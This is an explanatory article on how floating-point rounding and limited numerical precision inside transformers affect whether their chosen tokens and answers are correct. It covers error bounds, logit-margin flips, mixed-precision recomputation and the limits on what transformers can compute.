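# Numerical exactness inside transformers and the correctness of their outputs

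## What exactness and correctness mean in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It does this through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and computers round the result of nearly every operation. Training is a second source of imprecision, because a trained model often represents a quantity only roughly. The output is a discrete choice of token, so it can't be off by a small fraction as those numbers can. A model that receives "7+5=" either emits "12" or emits something else.

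It is hard to say how exact a transformer's internal computation must be for its output to be correct, partly because both "exact" and "correct" are ambiguous. "Exact" can describe the arithmetic, the quantity that the internal state represents, or how closely a second run repeats the first. "Correct" can mean that the output has the same tokens as some other run, or that it gives the right answer. Distinguishing these meanings requires some background on how a transformer processes a token and how computers store numbers.

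### From token to logit

Our example is the prompt "7+5=", and we assume that the vocabulary has a single token for "12". Some vocabularies split numbers into digits, which would make the explanation longer but not otherwise change it. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write out a transformer's whole computation as an algorithm short enough to follow in words.

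The model first looks up each token's vector in the embedding table and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The last position, which holds "=", matters most here because the scores for the next token come from there. Its vector is the starting value of the residual stream, also called the hidden state, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

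Each layer then makes two additions to this vector, which we can write h:

h ← h + attention(h at this position and all earlier ones)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention moves information between positions, such as from the "7" and the "5" to the final "=". The layer multiplies the vector at "=" by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position up to and including "=" by two other matrices to get keys and values. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "=".

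The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets every negative entry to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Li and colleagues leave out a rescaling step that real transformers apply in each layer, but their outline still holds when that step is included.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row produces a logit, the raw score for its token. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. If "12" has a logit of 9.1 and the runner-up "13" has 7.4, the margin between them is 1.7. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again to choose the next one. Many chat systems instead draw the token at random, with probabilities computed from the logits, but numerical error is easier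 to study with greedy decoding because the choice involves no randomness.

### What rounding does to small integers

The numbers in all of these steps are floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. As Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, sets out, each one consists of a sign, a power of two, and a significand, which is a string of binary digits beginning with 1. The number of digits in the significand fixes the precision. When a computer adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two such numbers, it has to round the result to another number in the format, so that

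computed result = true result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

The bound u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that one rounding can make. With p significant bits and rounding to the nearest value, it equals 2^−p. (The bound assumes that the result stays within the format's normal range.)

Three number formats are common in work on transformers. The roundoffs and largest values below come from *Mixed-precision finite element kernels and assembly* (2024), and the last column is calculated from the number of significant bits.

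| Format | Significant bits | Exponent bits | Unit roundoff | Largest value | Holds every integer up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 3.91 × 10⁻³ | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 256 |
| FP16 | 11 | 5 | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.55 × 10⁴ | 2,048 |
| FP32 | 24 | 8 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 16,777,216 |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number but divide them differently between range and precision. BF16 has the same wide range as FP32 but is eight times coarser than FP16.

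BF16 can represent values as large as 10³⁸, but the first positive integer it cannot represent exactly is 257. Neighbouring BF16 values are 1 apart between 128 and 256, and 2 apart between 256 and 512. The number 257 therefore falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last significant bit is zero, which is 256. The same rule rounds 259 up to 260.

One consequence is that the order of additions starts to matter. In BF16,

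(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256,

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

Starting at 256 and adding 1 a thousand times, rounding to BF16 after each addition, gives 256. Real hardware often does better by keeping the running total in a wider format and rounding to BF16 only at the end. A wider format still has the same problem, but at larger numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight decimal numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 shuffled orders produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. The error is larger when the numbers differ greatly in size. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

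Numerical exactness matters throughout a transformer because its computation consists largely of long sums. Every entry of every matrix product is a sum over hundreds or thousands of terms, and the residual stream is a running total.

### Three meanings of "exact"

Arithmetic exactness means that the rounded computation gives the same values as real-number arithmetic would with the same weights. It is rare in ordinary models, but a model can be designed to have it. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) builds a small story-writing network into the layers of a larger language model that runs in BF16. The small network is trained so that every intermediate value in its compiled form is an integer between −256 and 256, because BF16 represents all integers in that range exactly.

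Representational exactness means that the hidden state determines the intermediate value the task needs, such as the sum in "7+5=". Suppose one number in the state, s, equals the sum plus some error. If the error is always smaller than one half, rounding s to the nearest integer always recovers the sum, so the representation is exact even though s is rarely a whole number. If the error can reach 0.75, a value of 11.75 could come from a true sum of 11 or 12, so the state no longer determines the sum.

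Bitwise reproducibility means that repeated runs give identical bits. It carries no promise about accuracy.

None of these guarantees another. A network with small integer weights can do exact arithmetic but keep only the tens digit of a sum. Its representation is then inexact, because it stores 12 and 17 identically. Conversely, rounding might leave s at 12.0625, the next BF16 value above 12. The arithmetic is then inexact, but the state still identifies 12 unambiguously. This would remain true if a second run gave 11.9375, so an exact representation does not require reproducible bits either.

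A computation can return the same bits on every run and still be wrong. A machine that always computes (256 + 1) + 1 from left to right in BF16 will return 256 every time, and nobody can tell from that result alone whether the true total was 256, 257 or 258. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two BF16 matrices, each with 2,048 rows and columns, a thousand times on a graphics processor and got identical bits each time, although such a product involves rounding throughout. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs of whole language models also repeated bit for bit within BF16 and within FP16, but that the two formats often produced different texts.

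For the remaining pair, exact arithmetic guarantees reproducible bits only if every run is exact, since every run then gives the same values. One exact run does not guarantee that the next will be exact. Adding 256 + (1 + 1) gives the true total, 258, but if the software adds the terms in another order on the next run, the result changes to 256. Software does change the order in practice. Thinking Machines traces much of the variation in commercial language models' answers to the number of requests that a server handles together, which affects how the software splits up its sums.

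Exactness of any kind does not make a model good at its task. Exact arithmetic guarantees only that the machine computes what the weights specify, and a model with those weights may still perform poorly. Chawla and Dhiman's compiled story generator produced the same characters as a separate integer version of the same network in every run they checked. However, it predicts unseen stories less well than a comparable small model without the integer constraint, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894, where lower is better. The two models also differ in other ways, so the integer constraint does not account for the whole gap.

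### Same tokens, same answer, right answer

Token agreement and semantic correctness are also separate properties of outputs. Two runs have token agreement if they emit the same sequence of tokens. A run is semantically correct if its decoded answer is true, whatever tokens express it. For example, "12", "twelve" and "7 plus 5 makes 12" are different token sequences, but all are correct answers to "What is 7 plus 5?"

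Changing a model's number format can change its text much more often than it changes whether its answer is correct. Du and colleagues ran the small open model TinyLlama-1.1B in BF16 and in FP16 on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The two versions gave identical token sequences on 41% of the problems and the same final answer on 58%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical text in the two formats 26.2% of the time, but its two programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6% of the problems.

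The 97.6% figure measures agreement between the two formats, not correctness. The Qwen model solves about half of HumanEval, so roughly half of that agreement consists of programs that fail in both formats. Agreement in the final answer is a weaker but more useful condition than token agreement, though it still only compares two runs with each other. Determining whether either run is right requires checking its answer against the correct one or, for code, running the tests.

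Two solutions of two hundred tokens can differ in only one token and still reach different answers, if that token is a digit in the result.

### Four combinations

A model that represents a sum only approximately can still output exactly "12", mostly because of the last step. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit and discards all other information in the logits, so an error has no effect on the chosen token unless it changes which logit is highest. TinyLlama, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its logits take up 512,000 bits at 16 bits each, while the choice of one token carries only about 15 bits.

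A toy output layer makes this concrete. Let the logit for each whole number n be

z(n) = 2ns − n²,

where s is again the model's internal estimate of the sum. This is the kind of function that a real output matrix can compute, because for each n it is just a multiple of s plus a constant. The number with the highest logit is always the one closest to s. At s = 12 the logits for 11, 12 and 13 are 143, 144 and 143. At s = 11.75 they are 137.5, 138 and 136.5. Every logit has moved by several units, the margin has halved, and the output is still "12". What counts is how the error changes the gaps between logits, and theory can state that condition exactly.

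Emitting a token also removes part of the error. When "12" re-enters the model as input, the embedding table returns the same vector, however small the margin by which "12" was selected. But the vectors that the model keeps for earlier positions still carry their errors.

Internal exactness and external correctness can therefore combine in four ways. The table uses "exact" in the representational sense, so s always equals the true sum in the exact rows but can be off by as much as 0.75 in the approximate rows.

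| Inside | Output | Example for "7+5=" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Right | s = 12, and "12" has the highest logit |
| Approximate | Right | s = 11.75, which a true sum of 11 could also produce; "12" still has the highest logit |
| Exact | Wrong | s = 12, but another part of the hidden state adds 2 to the logit for "13", and the model emits "13" |
| Approximate | Wrong | s = 12.625, and the model emits "13" |

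A model can hold the right answer in its hidden state and still output a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, using a simple memory task. The prompt assigns a word to one key, continues with filler text, assigns a different word to a second key, and after more filler asks for the first word. The researchers took the trials in which Qwen2.5-3B answered with a wrong word from the list of candidates and trained a probe, a small model that reads a quantity out of hidden states, on the final layer. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right word in 74% of these trials, against about 2% by chance, so the information had usually reached the final layer even though the model chose another word. When the probe failed, the word may have been missing from the state, or the probe may have been too simple to find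 it.

The evidence from arithmetic is less clear. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and trained probes to read the first digit of the true sum from the model's internal state. The best probes were right more than 90% of the time on a set of problems, about half of which the model had got wrong. Such a probe must have found the correct digit in at least roughly 80% of the problems the model got wrong, even if it never missed on the others. Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the state holds partial, noisy information about the result than that it holds the correct sum. On their account, a probe learns to clean up this information, while the model's own output layer may fail to decode it fully. If they are right, many of these errors belong in the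 bottom row of the table.

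## Theory: how large an error must be to change the output

The exact condition under which an internal error changes the highest logit takes two lines of algebra. Write h for the final hidden state, just before the output matrix, and u_j for the row of that matrix that belongs to token j. The logit of token j is the dot product z_j = u_j·h. Suppose that token i has the highest logit and that the state is off by an error vector e. Each logit then changes by its own amount, u_j·e, and token j overtakes token i exactly when

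(u_j − u_i)·e > z_i − z_j.

The right-hand side is the gap between the two logits without the error. The output changes if and only if the inequality holds for at least one token j. Du and colleagues prove the same condition for logit changes from any cause, if no two tokens tie for first place.

Only the component of e along u_j − u_i affects the comparison between tokens i and j. An error at right angles to that direction, however large, changes both logits equally and leaves their difference the same. The shortest error that brings j level with i has length (z_i − z_j) / ‖u_j − u_i‖, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. A token ranked below the runner-up can therefore need a smaller error to draw level with i, if its row differs enough from u_i.

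The toy output layer from the previous section, z(n) = 2ns − n², illustrates the condition. Its state is the single number s, and the row for each n is the single number 2n. At s = 12, the token "12" scores 1 higher than "13", and their rows differ by 26 − 24 = 2. An error of e in s therefore makes "13" score higher than "12" when 2e > 1, or e > 1/2.

Often the error vector is unknown, and we have only a limit on how far any logit can have moved. We can then use a cruder test. If every logit has moved by less than half the margin, the token can't have changed, because the top logit has fallen by less than half the margin and every other logit has risen by less than half. But the token can stay the same even when logits move much further. At s = 11.75, the logit for "12" in the toy layer has moved by 6, which is twelve times half the margin, and the output is still "12" because the neighbouring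 logits moved almost as far in the same direction. The test can also be too cautious for real models, where Du and colleagues note that the logits that move furthest are rarely the top two.

So far the output multiplication itself has been exact. In practice each logit also picks up a rounding error of its own, r_j, and the condition becomes

(u_j − u_i)·e + (r_j − r_i) > z_i − z_j.

These extra errors can change the chosen token even when the hidden state is exact. Storing the logits in BF16 is enough to do this. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.05 and 20.00 both round to 20, and the choice between them then depends on the software's tie-breaking rule. Du and colleagues found an exact tie at the point of divergence in 30 of 59 school mathematics problems where TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 texts diverged.

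### How likely a flip is

Suppose that rounding adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.026 to every logit. That figure is the root-mean-square difference that Du and colleagues measured between TinyLlama's logits in BF16 and in FP16. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.026 ≈ 0.037. The probability that a given token overtakes the top-ranked one is the probability that this difference exceeds the gap between their unrounded logits.

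| Gap between the two logits | Probability that the lower one overtakes |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | about 3 in 100 million |
| 5.9 | practically zero |

The last gap, 5.9, is the median margin that Du and colleagues found on problems where the two formats agreed, and it equals 160 standard deviations. Very small gaps are rare, but a long answer is likely to contain some. The margin was below 0.001 at 0.7% to 1.4% of steps, or one to three steps in a 200-token answer. Under the Gaussian model, the error at each of those steps has a nearly 50% chance of changing which token is chosen.

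Du and colleagues point out that real logit errors are neither Gaussian nor independent. An error in the shared hidden state moves two logits by similar amounts if their rows in the unembedding matrix are similar. If the errors of the top two logits had a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference would fall to 0.012, and logits 0.05 apart would swap order in about one of every 100,000 steps instead of 9% of steps. The table is a guide to orders of magnitude for one model and one pair of formats.

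### Rounding in a long sum

Rounding-error analysis, a classical branch of numerical mathematics, derives limits on these errors from the number format and the order of operations. It starts from the rule in the previous section, which reads fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + δ) if fl(...) stands for the computed value of an expression. The size of δ is at most the unit roundoff u. Take a dot product with three terms, added from left to right. The computer gets

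((w₁x₁(1+δ₁) + w₂x₂(1+δ₂))(1+δ₃) + w₃x₃(1+δ₄))(1+δ₅).

The first product carries three factors of the form (1+δ), one from its own multiplication and two from the additions that follow. In a dot product with d terms, no product carries more than d of them. A string of n such factors differs from 1 by at most γ(n) = nu / (1 − nu), as long as nu is below 1. Therefore

|fl(w·x) − w·x| ≤ γ(d) × (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + ... + |w_d x_d|).

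The sum on the right uses absolute values, so if large positive and negative terms cancel, the true result can be much smaller than that sum, and the relative error can be much larger than γ(d).

TinyLlama's hidden state has 2,048 entries. In FP32, γ(2,048) is about 0.00012, so the error is at most 0.012% of the absolute sum. In FP16, du equals 1, and in BF16 it equals 8, so the formula gives no limit for either format. The BF16 running total that stuck at 256 showed that the error can in fact be large.

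Graphics processors usually avoid this problem by multiplying 16-bit inputs and adding the products in FP32. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) allows for such mixed precision, with separate roundoffs for the inputs to matrix products, the running sums, the nonlinear functions and the residual stream. By its formula, rounding both inputs to BF16 can cause an error of up to 0.8% of the sum of the absolute products, while 2,048 additions in FP32 add only another 0.01%. The paper analyses the layers but not the output matrix, where the same dot-product limit applies. If the absolute products behind each of two logits add up to 100, each logit could be off by 0.8, so the limit guarantees their order only if they differ by more than 1.6.

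That guarantee assumes that every rounding error has its maximum size and the least favourable sign. If the signs were random, the errors would partly cancel, and their total would typically grow with √d, which is about 45 for d = 2,048. Mathematicians have proved this for stochastic rounding, which randomly picks the representable number just above or just below the exact result, with odds that make the average correct. In BF16, for example, 256 + 1 becomes 256 or 258 with equal probability. For matrix products, *LAMP* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) gives an error constant of d under deterministic rounding and, with high probability, roughly √d under stochastic rounding.

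Rounding to the nearest value is deterministic, so for most real systems √d is an estimate that can fail. For example, repeatedly adding 1 to 256 in BF16 loses exactly 1 each time, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Du and colleagues use the √d estimate to argue that the output multiplication produces about 98% of TinyLlama's logit error and the 22 layers before it only about 2%. Their calculation assumes that each of the 2,048 additions in a logit is rounded to 16 bits, which is not true of hardware that adds in FP32. The split is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test experimentally than as a theoretical result.

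### Errors inside the layers

An error that arises early passes through the remaining layers before it reaches a logit. Each layer adds new rounding errors and can also magnify the ones it receives. Numerical analysts measure this magnification with a condition number, the largest possible ratio of the relative change in a function's output to the small relative change in its input that caused it. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues work out condition numbers and rounding limits for each part of a transformer.

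*Normalisation* rescales the vector before attention and the MLP in most current models. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its overall size, which adds only a small relative rounding error to each entry, whatever the input. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average entry, which can cancel leading digits, so its rounding error depends more on the input. Both versions can also magnify an error already in the input. The condition number measures this magnification. For RMSNorm with equal scaling of all entries, and errors measured relative to the largest entry, it can reach (√d + 1)/2 for a vector of d entries, or about 23 for d = 2,048. This happens when one entry is far larger than all the others, and trained language models often have such outliers.

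*The MLP* is relatively easy to handle. Setting negative entries to zero never enlarges an error, and the smooth function that GPT-2 uses instead multiplies an error by less than 8/7. Most of the new rounding error comes from the two matrix products. Magnification becomes a problem if the weights are large but their contributions mostly cancel, because an ordinary error is then large relative to the output.

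*Attention* is more sensitive to rounding error because softmax depends on the differences between scores. Two scores of exactly 100 give weights of 50% and 50%. Raise one score and lower the other by BF16's unit roundoff, 0.39%, and the weights become 69% and 31%. The same change has almost no effect if one score is already 20 higher than the other. An attention head is therefore fragile when its highest scores are large and close together.

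The softmax in attention divides by a sum with one term per position, so the standard bound on the sum's relative rounding error grows with input length. For a million positions in FP32, it is about 6%. In practice, almost all of these terms can be so small that adding them leaves the running total unchanged. In an example by Budzinskiy and colleagues, only 100 of a million terms matter, and the bound falls to about 140 unit roundoffs, or less than 0.001%. The example needs a large term early in the sum. Trained models often have one, since many heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens.

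### Why worst-case bounds explode with depth

A model with L layers makes 2L additions to the residual stream. If E_m is the largest possible error after addition number m, the bounds for the separate parts combine into

E_m ≤ Λ_m E_{m−1} + Ψ_m.

Ψ_m is the new rounding error. Λ_m is an amplification factor of the form 1 + χ/m^υ, where χ depends on the weights and υ describes how quickly the stream grows with depth. The factor includes a 1 because the old stream, with its error, goes straight into the new one. Every later factor multiplies an early error.

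GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and so makes 96 additions. Suppose χ = 1. If the stream stays the same size (υ = 0), every factor is 2, and an error from the first addition can be multiplied by 2⁹⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁸. This multiplier falls to about 5 million if the stream grows as the square root of m, and to about 50 if it grows in proportion to m. The stream's growth reduces the multiplier because normalisation divides a longer vector by a larger number, which shrinks an error of fixed size by more.

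These figures still understate how loose the bound is. In GPT-2 XL, the weights make χ much larger than 1, so the bound is enormous however the stream grows. Budzinskiy and colleagues measured the actual error by comparing the FP32 computation with a 64-bit one on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The error in the trained model grew exponentially with depth, but slowly, and they call their bound "practically vacuous" for this model.

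The gap arises because the bound multiplies together the worst case at every addition, in which the incoming error points in the direction that the next block magnifies most. This is unlikely at any one addition and far less likely at all 95. If the true factor were 1.05 each time, the 95 factors would multiply to about 100, compared with 4 × 10²⁸ for a factor of 2.

The bounds also overstate the new rounding error, although this matters less because Ψ_m enters the total only once. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared worst-case bounds with measured FP32 errors for individual operations on four types of graphics processor. For transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The paper aimed to let customers check that a remote provider had run the agreed model, so it also tested deliberate tampering. Perturbations within the worst-case bounds defeated the check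 in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. None succeeded when the limits were based on measured errors. Worst-case bounds therefore allow harmful errors that an adversary can construct, although ordinary rounding errors are far smaller than the bounds.

An error bound that is useless as a numerical estimate can still correctly predict how the error scales. Suppose we multiply all the matrices that write into the residual stream by the same constant. According to the theory, if the stream grows by that constant, the absolute error does too, and the relative error stays the same. Budzinskiy and colleagues found this pattern in a randomly initialised GPT-2 XL. In the trained model, the pattern did not hold for constants between 2 and 5, where the stream's behaviour also changed, but it returned above 5.

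### Controlling error one step at a time

Even if nobody can usefully bound the error of the whole model, it may be possible to control the error at each step. LAMP (look-ahead mixed precision) takes this approach. It first computes an intermediate result in low precision, then checks which entries the next operation is most sensitive to and recomputes only those in high precision.

LAMP's main application is attention. The low-precision step computes the scores y_j from queries and keys, and the next operation is the softmax, which turns them into weights z_j. A small relative error in y_j changes its own weight by an amount proportional to z_j(1 − z_j)|y_j|. The weights must still sum to one, so the others together change by the same amount in the opposite direction. The rule is therefore to recompute a score if

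2 z_j (1 − z_j) |y_j| > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the user picks. Take τ = 0.1. A score of 10 with a weight of one half gives 5, so it needs recomputing. A score of 10 with a weight of 0.999 gives 0.02 and can stay as it is, and so can nearly any score with a tiny weight.

Budzinskiy and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-2 XL, again with 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They compared the model's next-token predictions with those of the same model run entirely in FP32, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Recomputing 0.3% of the scores cut the divergence by a factor of 12, recomputing 1.6% cut it by a factor of 83, and recomputing 7.6% cut it by a factor of 385. The top-ranked token also changed less often. With about 0.9% of scores recomputed, adding up the scores in BF16 came as close to the FP32 results as using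 a format with three more significant bits for all of them.

Two comparisons in the same experiments show that it matters which scores are recomputed. Recomputing an equal number of random scores made no difference. Neither did recomputing the scores with the most cancellation in their dot products, where rounding causes the largest relative errors. An error's effect depended on how the softmax transformed it, much as the flip condition depends on the direction of e as well as its length.

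LAMP has so far been tested only on GPT-2 models, with its rule applied only to attention scores. The researchers simulated the low-precision arithmetic in software because current chips do not offer it in the form they need, so they report no gain in speed. The mathematical analysis covers one softmax at a time, and the evidence that the model's final predictions improve is experimental.

### Faithful arithmetic and right answers

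This analysis compares a model's output with what the same model would produce in exact arithmetic, which can itself be wrong. Suppose the toy model's weights give s = 12.625 for 7 + 5, so that it emits "13" in exact arithmetic. A rounding error that lowers s by more than 0.125 makes it emit "12", which is correct, and more precise arithmetic would change the output back to "13".

In real models, changing the number format can also make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Du and colleagues ran the three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 GSM8K problems in both BF16 and FP16. It solved 9 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, and scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16.

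## Theory: what limited precision allows a transformer to compute

Unlike error bounds, which limit how far rounding can move the output of a model with fixed weights, expressivity theory studies whether any choice of weights, at a given precision and size, would solve a task on every input. Proving that such weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, but a proof that none exist means that no trained model meeting its assumptions can solve the task on every input. Those assumptions mostly concern how precision and size may grow with input length, because at any one length a large enough network could store all the answers.

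### Constant and logarithmic precision

A transformer has constant precision if every number it computes has at most c bits, where c stays the same however long the input is. It has logarithmic precision if the number of bits may grow in proportion to log n for an input of n tokens. Counting to n takes about log₂ n bits, so one logarithmic-precision number can hold a count of the whole input or a position in it. With c = 8, a number can take at most 256 values, so a constant-precision model has to spread any larger count over several numbers.

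Theorists compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The results below apply to transformers with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. Li and colleagues proved that, with constant precision, such a transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰, the class computed by fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. With logarithmic precision, the upper bound is TC⁰, which adds gates that detect whether more than half of their inputs are 1. Mathematicians proved in 1987 that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute this majority function.

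### Adding and multiplying

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences for arithmetic in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. Their transformers have a fixed number of layers, read numbers a few digits at a time and write the answer without intermediate steps. The table gives the width each task requires.

| Task | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
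|---|---|---|
| Add two n-digit numbers | on the order of n² is enough | fixed |
| Add k numbers of up to n digits | grows faster than any polynomial | fixed |
| Multiply two n-digit numbers | grows faster than any polynomial | on the order of n² is enough |

The hard part of adding two numbers is the carry, which can travel the whole length of the number, as in 9999 + 1. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right produces one (its digits sum to 10 or more) and every column in between passes it on (its digits sum to 9). For two n-digit numbers, that makes about n²/2 pairs of columns, and a circuit of AND and OR gates can check them all at once instead of following the carry digit by digit.

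Adding many numbers is harder because it includes counting. If each of k numbers is 0 or 1, their sum determines whether more than half of them are 1, which AC⁰ circuits cannot compute. Multiplication also includes counting. In 101 × 101 = 10201, the middle digit is 1×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 2, the number of ones in 101. With longer numbers, and enough zeros between the digits to keep the column sums from overlapping, a single product can count any number of ones.

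These impossibility results are asymptotic. For any polynomial, there is some combination of k and n at which every constant-precision model narrower than that polynomial fails, but the theorems do not give the size at which failure starts. They also don't determine which practical number formats count as constant precision and which as logarithmic, since every practical format has a fixed number of bits. Feng and colleagues treat 4-bit and 8-bit formats as constant precision and FP32 as logarithmic, because they consider 32 bits the right scale for inputs of around 100,000 tokens.

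The experiments only partly test the theorems. They used models with three and five layers, trained from scratch in FP32 and in BF16. Both formats gave over 94% accuracy on sums of two numbers with up to 32 digits. On sums of three binary numbers, BF16 accuracy fell steeply between 7 and 10 digits, while FP32 stayed nearly perfect. The theorems do not predict this gap. Adding three numbers takes only two ordinary additions, which constant precision allows, so the gap more likely reflects how well training works in each format.

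The researchers also compressed Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, from BF16 to 4 bits. Accuracy on three-number sums dropped by nearly 20% as the numbers got longer. BF16, the low-precision format in the first experiment, was the high-precision one here. The compression method rounds the stored weights, whereas the theorems limit the precision of the numbers the model computes as it runs.

### Soft attention as an approximate lookup

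Algorithms often need to fetch a value from one exact position. Many proofs get this by assuming hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or shares it equally among ties. Softmax instead gives every position some weight. If the target scores g higher than each of the other n − 1 positions, then

weight on the target = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)).

With a gap of 10, the target gets 0.957 of the weight at n = 1,000 but only 0.18 at n = 100,000. Keeping the weight constant requires the gap to grow with ln n, so the target needs a gap of 14.6 to get 0.957 at n = 100,000.

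*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects several ways to build such a lookup by hand. To look up position q, one of them gives each position j the score 2qj − j². This is the same function as the toy output layer for "7+5=", and the highest score again goes to the nearest match. Position q scores d² higher than a position d steps away, so multiplying all the scores by 10 keeps nearly all the weight on q at any length. But at position 100,000 the scores are around 10¹⁰ even before the multiplication. Neighbouring FP32 numbers of that size are 1,024 apart, so FP32 cannot represent the difference of 1 between the score of q and that of an adjacent position.

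Another design encodes position x by normalising the four numbers (x, 1, −x, −1). Scores then never exceed 4, but the gap between the scores of neighbouring positions shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ by position 100. FP32 numbers just below 4 are more than ten times further apart. A third option gives each position its own entry in the vector, which keeps the numbers small and the gap at 1 but requires as many entries as there are positions. Nearly perpendicular vectors also keep the gap fixed, and their width grows only with log n.

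### Why attention blurs with length

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that ordinary transformers cannot keep their attention sharp indefinitely. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, no position can have a weight above e^δ/n. With a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, δ has a ceiling that does not depend on n, because each layer maps a bounded set of vectors to another bounded set. Every weight must therefore approach zero as the input grows. (The 2qj − j² lookup escapes the theorem because its position numbers have no upper limit.)

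How soon this happens depends heavily on δ. The researchers ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured δ in every attention head. In the two-billion-parameter model, δ averaged 5.69, which limits any single weight to about 7% at that length. The largest value in that model was 14.78, at which the limit has no effect until the input exceeds 2.6 million tokens. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the largest value was 32.74, and the input would have to exceed 10¹⁴ tokens. The theorem severely limits an average head but has practically no effect on those with the largest δ, though an average head may not need to single out one token.

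Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Blurring was only part of the problem, since the head could also give the wrong item the highest score on large sets. Sharpening the attention when the weights looked too spread out raised accuracy only to 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384. The smaller Gemma model did better on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks when the researchers fine-tuned it with this adjustment. A simpler adjustment in earlier work multiplies the scores by ln n. The weight on the other positions then shrinks roughly as n^(1−g), so it approaches zero as n grows if the original gap g is above 1.

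*SSA* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which large input values create large score gaps and attention collapses onto one token, whether or not that token is relevant. Both failures follow from the formula for the target's weight. Attention concentrates on one token when the gap is well above ln n and spreads across many tokens when it is well below.

### Different inputs, same rounded state

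When a head averages n tokens, each contributes only 1/n of its value to the result. In exact arithmetic, a later layer could still amplify a contribution that small, but rounding can erase it completely. Suppose that all the tokens are 1 except for a single 0, so that the average is 1 − 1/n. The largest BF16 number below 1 is 1 − 1/256, so from n = 512 onwards the average rounds to 1, and the model can't distinguish this input from one with no zero. The same happens from 4,096 tokens in FP16 and from about 34 million in FP32.

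The head could preserve the zero by instead storing the share of zeros, 1/n, which BF16 can hold to within 0.4% even for very large n. But the model still couldn't work out n exactly from that number, because the 256 counts from 257 to 512 share only 128 BF16 values.

In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a sequence with a copy that has its last token repeated once. They prove that if positional information fades with distance, a whole transformer's final states for the two inputs become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. At finite precision the states eventually become identical, so the model must produce the same output for both inputs.

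The paper also reports failures of Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. The model was asked for the last element of a string of ones ending in a zero, and it started to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 elements. When asked to count ones, it often answered 100 regardless of the true number. These failures are consistent with collapse, but outputs alone can't establish it, because a model can give a wrong answer even when its internal state contains the right answer. A hint that the element was "not necessarily a 1" helped considerably, which suggests that the zero was often still recoverable from the vectors at earlier positions.

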